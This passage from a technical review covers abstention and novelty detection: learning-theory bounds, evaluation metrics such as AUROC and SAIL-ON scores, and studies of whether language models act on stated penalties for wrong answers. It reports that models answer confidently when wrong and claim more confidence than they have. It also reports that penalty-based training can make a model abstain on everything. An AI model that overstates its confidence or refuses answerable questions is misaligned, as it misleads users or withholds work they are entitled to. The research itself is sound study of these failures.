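1. It calculates what the potential would be if the label were "yes", and again if the label were "no".
2. If both results are more than three-quarters of the current potential, it abstains.
3. Otherwise, it gives the answer that leaves the larger potential.
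4. If the answer is wrong, it discards every rule that would have given that answer.

In the wetness example, if ordinary readings are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the robot knows only that the threshold lies between 0.3 and 0.5, a random reading has a 20% chance of being undecided, so $\rho_1 = 0.2$. No threshold makes the drier of two surfaces unsafe and the wetter one safe, so $\rho_2 = 0$ and $d = 1$. With $\beta = 1{,}000$, the potential is 201.

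A reading of 0.4 would leave a potential of 101 with either label. This is about half of 201, so the robot answers. If it is wrong, it has halved the range where the threshold could be.

Later, that range might be only 0.0004 wide, which makes the potential 1.4. Either label for a reading in the middle would leave the potential at 1.2, 86% of its current value, so the robot abstains. Only one ordinary reading in 2,500 falls in this range, so the robot rarely abstains needlessly. It therefore risks a label when many ordinary readings are in doubt and abstains when almost none are.

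The limit on mistakes follows from the potential's size. It starts no higher than $(1+\beta)^d$, each mistake reduces it to three-quarters of its value or less, and it never falls below 1. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

$$\frac{d\ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3)}.$$

Needless abstentions are rare. The learner abstains only when the two possible potentials add up to more than 1.5 times the current one. The extra half must come from shattered sets that would stay shattered if the new input joined them. Each added input multiplies a set's weight by $\beta$, so for a random ordinary input this extra averages at most $1/\beta$ of the current potential. It therefore reaches half the potential with probability at most $2/\beta$, and the expected number of needless abstentions over $T$ rounds is at most $2T/\beta$.

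With $d = 5$ and a million rounds, the limits are:

| $\beta$ | Mistakes | Expected needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 240 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 120 | 2,000 |
| 230 | 95 | 8,700 |

The best choice of $\beta$ depends on how much worse a mistake is than a needless abstention. Judged by these limits, $\beta = 1{,}000$ is better than a million if a mistake is more than about 17 times as bad. If a mistake is 500 times as bad, the best $\beta$ is about 230. A developer who minimised the total number of errors would choose a far larger $\beta$ and permit more than twice as many mistakes.

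Goel and colleagues considered one size of shattered set at a time, and adding up the mistakes allowed for each size produced the $d^2$. The difference between their formula and the new one grows with the complexity of the rules. At $d = 50$, their formula gives an upper limit of about 34,500 mistakes in a million rounds, while the new one gives about 2,400 when $\beta$ is a million.

### When the ordinary distribution is unknown

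A learner that doesn't know what ordinary inputs look like can't calculate $\rho_k$. It can't safely estimate these probabilities from its history either, because the adversary may have inserted much of it. Goel and colleagues handled only special cases, such as classes with a VC dimension of 1. For those, their bound on the combined errors grew like $\sqrt{T\log T}$.

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee for every class with a finite VC dimension. Their method runs many candidate learners, each of which treats a different selection of past rounds as ordinary, and combines their answers. One of the selections will contain only ordinary rounds, though nobody knows which. Up to logarithmic factors, the method makes at most $T^{3a}$ mistakes and $d^2T^{1-a}$ needless abstentions, for any $a$ between 0 and 1/3. The best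 balance is at $a = 1/4$, where both grow like $T^{3/4}$. The guarantee holds against an *oblivious* adversary, which plans all its insertions before the first round.

In November, Blanchard and colleagues improved the limits to about

$$T^{\alpha}\ \text{mistakes and}\ d\,T^{1-\alpha}\ \text{needless abstentions},$$

for any exponent $\alpha$ from 0 up to, but not including, 1. With $d = 5$ and a million rounds, and with constants left out:

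| $\alpha$ | Mistakes | Needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 32 | 158,000 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 3/4 | 32,000 | 158 |

The product of the two limits is always $dT$, here five million, so halving one doubles the other. A learner that knows the ordinary distribution faces a much easier tradeoff. In the earlier table, allowing 120 more mistakes reduced needless abstentions from 2,000 to 2.

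The new algorithm still uses a potential, but it counts sets of past inputs instead of calculating probabilities. A set counts if the rules that fit all the past labels outside the set could still label its inputs in every possible way. The learner uses the total count, not an average, because an adversary could shrink an average by inserting thousands of copies of one input. The proof uses the fact that ordinary inputs could have arrived in any order. Only a limited number of past inputs would have caused an abstention if they had come last, so the latest ordinary input is unlikely to be one of them. Giving older inputs more weight removes a final logarithmic factor.

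No algorithm can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor. An example with 1,000 blocks of 1,000 inputs each shows why. Each block's inputs are drawn at random from its own 1,000 kinds of surface, exactly one of which is unsafe. One secretly chosen block contains the ordinary inputs, and the adversary inserted the other blocks.

A learner that calls every new kind of surface safe will make about 630 mistakes, one for each block in which the unsafe kind appears. A learner that abstains on new kinds until it has seen the unsafe one will abstain about 430 times per block. Only the abstentions in the ordinary block count, but the learner can't tell which block that is, so it can't abstain less there. Either way, it makes hundreds of errors. Edelman and Goel devised this hidden-block argument, and Blanchard and colleagues extended it to every VC dimension.

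The upper and lower limits grow at the same rate, but their values can be far apart. For $d = 5$ and a million rounds, the proven lower limit on both errors together is about 2. A simpler version of the algorithm, for which the paper gives all the constants, has upper limits of about 7,700 mistakes and 29,000 needless abstentions when $\beta$ is set to balance the errors. The best achievable result could lie almost anywhere between these limits.

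An *adaptive* adversary, which chooses each insertion after seeing how the learner has behaved, is harder to handle. Blanchard and colleagues have guarantees only for classes with extra structure, such as linear classifiers. For these, the limits include the factor $p^5(\ln T)^5$, where $p$ is the number of features. At a million rounds, $(\ln T)^5$ alone is about 500,000, so these guarantees are probably uninformative for any realistic number of rounds.

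### Could a deployed agent meet these assumptions?

A computer processor comes close to meeting the conditions for such a guarantee. In Blanchard and colleagues' motivating example, a processor saves time by guessing which way a program will branch and starting work before the branch is settled. The correct branch is soon revealed whether the processor guessed or waited, and a wrong guess only wastes some work. But the guarantee would still require a simple enough class of rules and a fast algorithm. The current algorithms are far too slow because calculating the potential typically takes time that grows exponentially with $d$.

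The delivery robot fits less well. It finds out whether a surface was safe when it calls its operator, but it may not find out when it drives on. If it sinks, the mistake is obvious, but if it crosses a closed lane without hitting anyone, it may never learn that it was wrong. Blanchard and colleagues also cover a learner that sees labels only after it answers, which is nearly the opposite of the robot's case. The mentor model is closer because its agent learns from what it asks.

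The injection model also counts every mistake equally. A limit of 240 mistakes in a million rounds might be excellent for sorting parcels but unacceptable if each mistake could injure somebody. The mentor model is again better suited to irreversible harm, although its agent can be only about as safe as its mentor. The mentor must also answer before the agent acts, and the model assumes that waiting does no harm. Waymo's remote staff couldn't meet that condition during the San Francisco power cut.

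A suitable measure of distance is harder to provide. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect OOD detector, which nobody has. The guarantee doesn't cover wet concrete that looks like dry pavement on camera, because copying the mentor's action from one to the other would be disastrous even though the images are similar. A moisture sensor could tell the surfaces apart, but it would also add a dimension to the input.

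The injection model doesn't need such a distance, but it assumes that one fixed rule from a known class labels every input correctly, including the inserted ones. This assumption could hold if the robot measures wetness and the danger depends only on wetness. It fails if a new kind of surface is dry and still can't bear the robot's weight. The class must also be simple. At a million rounds, with $\beta$ also at a million, the limit on mistakes exceeds the number of rounds once the VC dimension $d$ passes about 21,000. Modern neural networks have millions or billions of weights, and their VC dimension is usually at least that large.

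Knowing the ordinary distribution is more realistic for a company with a large fleet, which could estimate it from recordings that staff had checked. The guarantees suggest that this would be very useful. But the model requires ordinary inputs to keep coming from the same distribution, and pavements change with the seasons. After the first snowfall, a robot with only summer recordings could abstain on every street, and those abstentions would not count as errors under the guarantee.

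## How are the two errors measured?

Since the guarantees are so loose, developers mostly judge novelty detectors by testing them on a mixture of known and novel inputs. At any one threshold, a test yields two numbers: the share $f$ of known inputs that the agent wrongly flags and the share $m$ of novel inputs that it wrongly accepts. With a base rate $\pi$ and the costs $F$ and $M$ from the two-action rule, the average extra cost per input is

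$$(1-\pi)F f + \pi M m.$$

Most published tests condense their results into a score that weights the two errors in a way readers may not notice.

### AUROC and the 95% rule

*Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls AUROC and FPR95 the two most widely used scores. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random novel input gets a higher novelty score than a random known one, with ties counting half. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

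AUROC is also the average share of novelties caught, $1-m$, as $f$ runs from 0 to 1. Every value of $f$ counts equally, so half the weight goes to thresholds at which the delivery robot would stop at more than half of ordinary paving, and only a twentieth to thresholds at which it would stop at less than 5% of it.

A detector can have a good AUROC and still perform poorly at the thresholds people would use. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) reports a test of ODIN, a detector based on adjusted softmax confidence, with CIFAR-10 photographs as the known images. ODIN's AUROC on pictures of house numbers was 0.90, but at the threshold where it wrongly flagged 5% of known images as novel, it missed 51% of the house numbers.

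AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate either, and *What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that it can look too optimistic when novel inputs are rare. The usual alternative, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), depends on the share of novel inputs in the test rather than in deployment. In the earlier example, only 1.6% of the alarms from detector setting A were genuine, but 94% would be genuine in a test where half the inputs were novel. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) handles this by reporting the score separately for each share of novel inputs.

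FPR95 is one error rate measured when the other is fixed at 5%. Papers differ on which error they fix because they define "false positive" differently. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced ODIN, reports the share of novel inputs accepted when the detector accepts 95% of known ones. *What Information Matters?* reports the share of known inputs flagged as novel when the detector catches 95% of novel ones.

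The 2017 version of FPR95 does not measure how well a detector performs when false novelty is below 5%. Suppose detector X catches 60% of novelties while flagging 0.1% of known inputs, and 80% while flagging 5%. Detector Y catches none until it flags 4% of known inputs, but catches 85% at 5%. Y scores better on FPR95 because it misses 15% of novelties at that threshold, while X misses 20%. Suppose also that 100 of 100,000 inputs are novel and that missing one is as bad as stopping needlessly for 50 known inputs. X's errors at its stricter threshold are then as bad as 2,100 needless stops. Y's errors at 5% are as bad as about 5,700, which is worse than the 5,000 for having no detector.

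Detection error is a less common score with an explicit weighting. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) defines it as the lowest achievable chance of a wrong verdict when known and novel inputs are equally likely, which gives $f$ and $m$ equal weight. By the cost formula, equal weighting is right when $M/F = (1-\pi)/\pi$. For a robot that meets one novel input in 1,000, it is therefore right only if a missed novelty is 999 times as bad as a needless stop.

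### When the scores disagree

AUROC ignores wrong answers on known inputs. The *risk-coverage curve* counts them, because it plots the error rate on answered inputs against coverage. But it usually leaves out errors on novel inputs, because the tests traditionally contain no such inputs.

Suppose a classifier mislabels 10 surfaces in 100, and abstaining on the 20 most doubtful lowers its error rate on the other 80 to 3%. It has avoided 7.6 errors with 20 abstentions, which is worthwhile only if an error is more than about 2.6 times as bad as an abstention. Readers can work out this ratio at each point on the curve, but not from a single average over it.

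The *open-set classification rate* (OSCR) curve, from *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018), reflects both errors. It plots the share of all known inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly against the share of novel inputs that it accepts. Abstaining on a known input lowers the curve as much as mislabeling it. A robot that calls its operator for 20% of known surfaces and labels the rest correctly therefore scores the same on the vertical axis as one that never calls and mislabels 20%.

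Many papers also report the area under this curve. *GHOST* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) does too, but warns that the area shares many of AUROC's problems because it combines all possible thresholds, which is not how systems operate.

Franc and colleagues used synthetic data to show that AUROC and OSCR can rank methods in opposite orders. Their four methods share one classifier, are given the true distributions, and differ only in their rule for abstaining. The last column gives each method's error rate on the known inputs it accepts under the requirements of the test described earlier: accept at least 70% of known inputs and at most 20% of novel ones.

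| Method | Ranks inputs by | AUROC | OSCR | Error rate under the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Density ratio | 0.88 | 0.82 | 15.7% |
| B | A fixed mixture of both | 0.86 | 0.83 | 14.3% |
| C | Conditional risk | 0.76 | 0.86 | Cannot meet it |
| D | An adjustable mixture | 0.88 | 0.86 | 13.3% |

A has a higher AUROC than C but a lower OSCR. Neither score shows that C can't meet the requirement at all, or that B meets it with fewer errors than A even though B's AUROC is lower.

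The reversal depends on how accuracy is defined, however. Franc and colleagues measure it only on the known inputs that a method accepts, whereas the 2018 definition divides by all known inputs, so their version doesn't penalise needless abstention. Their figures still put limits on the original score. A's score must be at least 0.70, which is its AUROC minus its average error rate of 0.18. C's can be at most about 0.65, the product of its two scores, because its accuracy falls as it accepts more inputs. A therefore beats C on both measures under the original definition.

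Their tests on real images support the broader point without relying on OSCR. REACT was best at separating handwritten digits from clothes, with an AUROC of 0.985 against 0.956 for softmax confidence. But when each method had to accept 80% of the digits and at most 10% of the clothes, REACT's error rate on accepted digits was 0.64%, about 50 times the 0.013% for softmax confidence.

### Thresholds chosen with hindsight

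A robot has to use one threshold for everything it meets, but Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out that in a typical benchmark the threshold may change with each collection of novel images. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) notes that some researchers even optimise thresholds on the test set and report only the best result.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues instead set each threshold on separate data and kept it for every test. They compared ODIN with SNGP, which measures how far an image lies from the training data.

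| Detector and threshold | Known images flagged | House numbers missed | Tiny ImageNet photos missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, set on known images | 5% | 51% | 4% |
| ODIN, set on other novel images | 20% | 17% | 0.5% |
| SNGP, set on known images | 5% | 5% | 14% |
| SNGP, set on other novel images | 16% | 0.8% | 3% |

They also proposed AUTC, the area under the threshold curve. It is the average of the areas under two curves, $f$ and $m$ plotted against the threshold, so lower is better. A detector does well if it leaves a wide gap between the scores of known and novel inputs, because a slightly misplaced threshold then causes few extra errors.

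AUTC gives the two errors equal weight, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest changing the weights when one error is more serious. A detector can also have a better AUTC and still make more errors in use. On the Tiny ImageNet photographs, SNGP had a better AUTC than ODIN (0.26 against 0.34), although it missed more than three times as many novel images when both flagged 5% of known images as novel.

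### How DARPA scored agents

For an agent that works over days or weeks, the timing of an alarm matters too. SAIL-ON, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, tested agents in trials that began with ordinary episodes, such as days in a home or levels of a game. Something then changed without warning and stayed changed until the end of the trial.

DARPA SAIL-ON's *Program Metrics* counts a trial as correctly detected only if the agent raises its first alarm after the change. It also reports the share of trials with a false alarm before the change, and the average delay before detection, calculated only from correctly detected trials.

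These rules penalize false novelty heavily. If an agent has a 1% chance of a false alarm in each episode, false alarms will spoil 39.5% of trials with 50 ordinary episodes. At the customary rate of 5%, they would spoil 92%. To spoil no more than 5% of trials, the agent would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per episode. The rules also penalize one early alarm as much as never noticing the change. That may be fair if an alarm shuts down a factory, but it is harsh if the agent only asks somebody a question.

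Holder, Eaves and colleagues applied this scoring in *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties* to programs that infer a resident's activity from home sensors. Each trial lasted 200 days, with a change between days 30 and 50. Their system, OTACON, looks for a lasting shift in how surprising the sensor data are. They compared it with IncKS, a standard statistical test for drift in individual features, which they tuned to reduce its false alarms. Each result comes from 90 trials, and subtraction gives the share in which the program never detected the change.

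| Change | OTACON: correct / false alarm / never noticed | IncKS: correct / false alarm / never noticed |
|---|---|---|
| The resident's routine shifts | 94% / 3% / 2% | 12% / 88% / 0% |
| Another resident's data appear | 90% / 2% / 8% | 89% / 11% / 0% |
| Motion sensors fire at random | 57% / 11% / 32% | 90% / 9% / 1% |
| Daily activities speed up | 22% / 0% / 78% | 29% / 71% / 0% |
| Extra sensors switch on | 17% / 0% / 83% | 22% / 78% / 0% |

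The programs in the last two rows have similar shares of correct trials but make opposite errors. Someone who saw only that share would slightly prefer IncKS, even if each false alarm meant sending a technician to the house.

OTACON's low detection score for the extra sensors is also misleading because the change did no harm. After the change, OTACON's accuracy was about 4% higher than a baseline program's had been before it. OTACON adapts only when its performance has suffered, which seems sensible for this kind of change but counts as a failure in the detection score.

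SAIL-ON's reaction scores partly correct for this by measuring task performance after the change. One score divides the agent's performance by the sum of its own and the baseline's, so 0.5 means they did equally well. OTACON scored 0.60 when visitors came to the home, or roughly one and a half times the baseline's accuracy. But these scores don't penalize needless adaptation. Holder and colleagues also tested a program that retrained after every day as though each were novel, and OTACON only roughly matched its accuracy. That program had the advantage of receiving correct answers from the first day, whereas OTACON received them only after raising an alarm.

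### Fast detection by poor detectors

The delay score excludes failed trials, so a poor detector can look fast. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) used SAIL-ON's detection scores for a version of Angry Birds with changes such as inverted gravity or a new fan that blows objects sideways. The figures below are averages over eight kinds of change. A delay of 1 means the player noticed the change in the first altered level.

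| Player | Correctly detected trials | Delay, in levels |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96% | 1.1 |
| Datalab | 45% | 7.7 |
| Eagle's Wing | 45% | 9.5 |
| Random shots | 28% | 15.2 |
| Pig Shooter | 15% | 4.8 |

Pig Shooter, which always aims straight at a pig, had the lowest detection rate and the shortest delay of any program. Gamage and colleagues explain that its results rarely vary, so when it does detect a change, it does so quickly.

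The gap between humans and programs is probably smaller than it looks. Humans played one to four ordinary levels per trial, while programs played up to 40. With a 1% chance of a false alarm per level, false alarms would spoil 4% of trials with four ordinary levels and 33% of trials with 40. Humans also played only four altered levels, so their delay could not exceed four levels.

False alarms can also shorten the measured delay if a test doesn't exclude trials with early alarms, because a detector that sounds an alarm most of the time will sound one soon after a change. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) compares a new detector with an earlier one, RIQN, on simulated control tasks. After one change to a cart and pole, RIQN raised an alarm within 1.7 steps on average, while the new detector took 25. But RIQN's AUROC for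 that change was 0.52, barely better than chance, and its false-positive rate on the cart and pole reached 68%, while the new detector's stayed at or below 1%.

### Plotting the cost

Some researchers have tried to show how the ranking of classifiers changes with the relative weight given to each error. Cruz, Coleman and colleagues (2017), in *Open Set Intrusion Recognition for Fine-Grained Attack Categorization*, drew a "cost of unknown" curve for two classifiers of network traffic. The curve gives a weight $w$ to accuracy on kinds of traffic missing from the training data and $1-w$ to accuracy on known kinds. At $w = 0$, an ordinary classifier scored 91.1%, and one that rejects inputs far from its training data scored 90.1%. By $w = 7\%$ the second classifier had overtaken the first, and its lead grew as $w$ increased.

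The weight $w$ reflects both how bad a missed novelty is and how often new kinds of record occur. If one record in 1,000 is of a new kind, a weight of 7% means a missed novelty counts as about 75 times as bad as an error on a known record. If one in 100 is new, it counts as about 7 times as bad. The data were from 1999, and Cruz and colleagues offered the experiment as a check on their theory, with little relevance to modern networks.

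A plot of expected cost against the cost ratio keeps the two factors apart. The error rates for ODIN on house numbers are enough to sketch one. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are novel. The total costs, in needless stops, are:

| Cost of a missed novelty | ODIN, flags 5% | ODIN, flags 20% | No detector | Stop at everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 750 | 2,020 | **500** | 9,900 |
| 20 | **1,510** | 2,280 | 2,000 | 9,900 |
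| 100 | 5,590 | **3,640** | 10,000 | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 51,400 | 18,900 | 100,000 | **9,900** |

Having no detector is best up to a cost ratio of about 10, the 5% threshold from there up to about 42, and the 20% threshold up to about 470. Above that, the agent should treat every image as novel. The AUROC is 0.90 in all four rows.

Recent benchmarks have mostly added more scores rather than weighting the two errors by their consequences. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of tests on medical images, uses AUROC as its main score and also combines two precision-recall scores, one for recognising known images and one for novel ones. It calls the combined score "balanced", which is itself a judgement about the two errors. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), for agents trained by trial and error, reports AUROC, detection delay and a false-alarm rate side by side. For certain faults, some of its detectors had a useful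 AUROC but raised many false alarms when the threshold was low enough to catch 95% of anomalies. Readers can see this because the figures are reported separately, but they must still decide how much each one matters.

### Can a benchmark know its users' costs?

A defender of AUROC can reply that a benchmark shouldn't fix how serious each error is, because the same detector might sort parcels for one user and screen X-rays for another. *STOOD-X methodology* (2025) makes the related argument that AUROC avoids bias because it doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

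No single cost ratio suits everyone, as the reply says. But averaging equally over every rate of false novelty is also a choice, and it suits hardly anyone, since few users would accept an agent that stops at half of all known inputs. Benchmark designers can avoid choosing by publishing $f$ and $m$ at many thresholds, so that users can apply their own costs and base rates. Franc and colleagues prefer to state a requirement and report whether each method meets it. They acknowledge that somebody must then choose achievable limits, but consider this better than an incomplete or inconsistent ranking.

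AUROC is still a reasonable summary when one detector misses fewer novelties than another at every rate of false novelty. That detector is at least as good whatever the two errors cost, and it will have the higher AUROC. The costs matter to the choice when the detectors' ROC curves cross, and you can't tell from AUROC alone whether they do.

Even a full set of error rates describes only the novelties in the test. If 100 of 10,000 images are novel and one miss counts as much as 100 needless stops, the total error can be expressed in needless stops. When the novel images are house numbers, that total is about 3,600 at the better ODIN threshold and about 990 at the better SNGP threshold. When they are Tiny ImageNet photographs, it is about 925 for ODIN and about 1,900 for SNGP. A user who knows exactly how much worse a miss is than a needless stop would still need to know which kind of novelty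 to expect.

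## Do language models weigh the cost of a mistake?

A developer who knows how bad each error is can set a robot's threshold accordingly. A user can give a language model the same kind of information in a prompt, for example by saying that a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and "I don't know" scores zero. Several research groups have tested whether models act on such instructions and whether training can make them do so.

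These studies test only part of how a model handles novelty, because a model may not know the answer to a familiar kind of question. For example, it has seen many questions about birthdays, even if it never learned the date that a user wants. This is more like the delivery robot encountering a smudged house number than wet concrete. A wrong answer that the model should have withheld resembles missed novelty, and a needless abstention resembles false novelty. But a model could avoid both errors in these studies and still fail on a new kind of question.

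### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. Each confidently gave a wrong answer, and one described a closed-end fund traded on the New York Stock Exchange.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces models' false statements partly to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word. A model can learn spelling from its patterns, but it can't infer one person's birthday from another's. The paper proves that, in a simplified setting, the rate of false statements after this stage is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

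Later training could correct this, but developers choose between models largely by accuracy, which counts an abstention as a wrong answer. A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average than "I don't know". Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

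| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-mini** | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| **o4-mini** | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 8% of the credit for a right one. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini. When it had abstained earlier, it gave about 6 fewer right answers per 100 questions and about 56 fewer wrong ones.

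Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$. By Chow's rule, the model should then answer only when its chance $p$ of being right satisfies

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

A penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%. Giving partial credit $t$ for abstaining and zero for a wrong answer creates the same incentive. Kalai and colleagues mostly used this version because it is easier to follow. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should guess only when it is more than 75% sure.

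### Telling models the price of an error

They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with rules equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores, so each would have done better by never answering. At a penalty of 1, all four scored above zero:

| Score at a penalty of 1 | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with consistency check |
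|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| **GPT-5** | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| **Grok 4** | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

For the consistency check, a model answered each question twice, compared the two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. When the question didn't state the rule, this cut Gemini's wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but it also cut its right answers from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the check. But losing 10 right answers to prevent 19 wrong ones is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the reward for a right one. With GPT-5, the check prevented 30 wrong answers and lost 7 right ones.

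Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models hardly changed how often they abstained when the penalty for a wrong answer changed. The penalty ranged from 0.1 to 100, which should move the confidence threshold for answering from 9% to 99%. They also asked the models how confident they were, and compared each decision with the one that the stated confidence called for. The table gives averages for penalties of 10 and above on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The scores allow for the size of the penalty, and a model that never answered would score zero.

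| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit it | Score, model decides | Score, threshold applied to stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

GPT-5-nano was about 51% confident on average, yet it kept answering even when it needed to be at least 91% sure. Withholding the models' answers whenever their confidence fell below the threshold avoided most of the loss. Every score was still below zero because the models were overconfident as well as unresponsive to the threshold. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

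Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found the same pattern in 11 leading models on mathematics, medical and science questions. Even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100, the models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong.

It isn't clear why the models on SimpleQA responded more. Kalai and colleagues gave the threshold directly, while the other two groups stated penalties, but Kalai and colleagues got similar results in a small check with penalties. The type of question may matter more, because a model can always attempt a mathematics problem but may more easily detect that it can't recall an obscure date.

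### Willingness to abstain is not a response to stakes

A model may abstain more because a rule makes errors expensive, or merely because the prompt mentions abstaining. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the two effects. The study used 12 versions of small open models, taken from three stages of training in four model families, and 500 factual questions. Half the prompts added one line, which told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". Average abstention rates were:

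| | No rule | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 0.75$ | $t = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the line** | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| **With the line** | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. The models abstained about as often when errors carried a small penalty as when they carried a large one, so an evaluator who saw only the 91% might wrongly conclude that they were weighing the penalty. The agents that quit risky tasks more often when their instructions required it may also have been reacting to wording, since those tests didn't vary the stakes.

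Without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 points as the threshold rose. An agent with fixed beliefs that follows the rule would never answer a question at a 90% threshold if it declined the same question at 50%. One of the 12 versions did this on 40% of questions.

Abstention was already at 93%, so it had little room to rise. But four other models abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line in place, and the higher threshold added at most 3.4 points.

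Moon also checked whether the models' poor decisions came from not knowing how likely they were to be right. The prompt showed a model its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct, and the threshold, then asked whether to submit the answer or abstain. The model only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.037, rising to 0.182 when the prompt contained the numbers but no question or answer. Some models also considered their own opinion of the answer, so the test doesn't isolate the comparison perfectly. Still, better self-knowledge alone probably would not have fixed their decisions.

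Small changes in wording had larger effects than the threshold did. With the threshold at 75%, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. When the models were allowed to abstain but given no threshold, the rate was 55%.

These models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the results may not apply to much larger ones. The four leading models on SimpleQA did respond to the threshold, but too weakly.

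### Training with a penalty for errors

If instructions don't work well, developers can put the penalty into training. Mohamadi and colleagues' method, Reinforced Hesitation, does this with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores $-L$, where $L$ is a penalty the developer chooses.

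One experiment trained separate copies of a small model, with different penalties for wrong answers, on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The copy trained with no penalty got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. The copies trained with penalties of 1, 2 or 5 got less than 2% wrong. They abstained on roughly 5 to 10% of the easier puzzles and 60 to 95% of the harder ones, so they had learned to abstain mainly on puzzles they were likely to get wrong.

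Results for a larger model on competition mathematics show the price of each improvement:

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 avoided about 5 wrong answers per 100 problems and lost one right answer, a trade almost anyone would accept. Raising it from 5 to 10 avoided 2.4 wrong answers but lost 18.9 right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is at least about eight times as bad as losing a right one.

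Asking the most cautious copy first and passing the problem to a less cautious one whenever it abstains can recover some of the lost answers. A chain from the copy with a penalty of 10 down to the copy with a penalty of 1 got 88.5% of problems right and 6.9% wrong. It gave as many right answers as the model trained without a penalty and about two-fifths fewer wrong ones, using 1.5 attempts per problem on average.

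### How a penalty can train a model into silence

The puzzle model abstained on everything when the penalty was 20. With a penalty of 10, its abstention rate on the easier puzzles reached 97% partway through training, then fell to 10%.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how such a collapse can happen. Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, and a model has a 90% chance of being right on half its questions and a 30% chance on the rest. Answering earns an average of 0.6 per question in the first half and loses 1.8 in the second, so the model should answer the first half and decline the second. But if the same internal parameters control its willingness to answer both, the larger loss makes it less willing to answer any question.

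Developers usually add an anchor, a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, and they might expect this to stop the slide. Let $a$ be the probability that the model answers, $v$ the log-odds of answering, $v_0$ their original value and $\beta$ the strength of the anchor. On a question with a chance $p$ of a right answer, training pushes $v$ in proportion to

$$a(1-a)\,\big[\,p - (1-p)L - \beta(v - v_0)\,\big].$$

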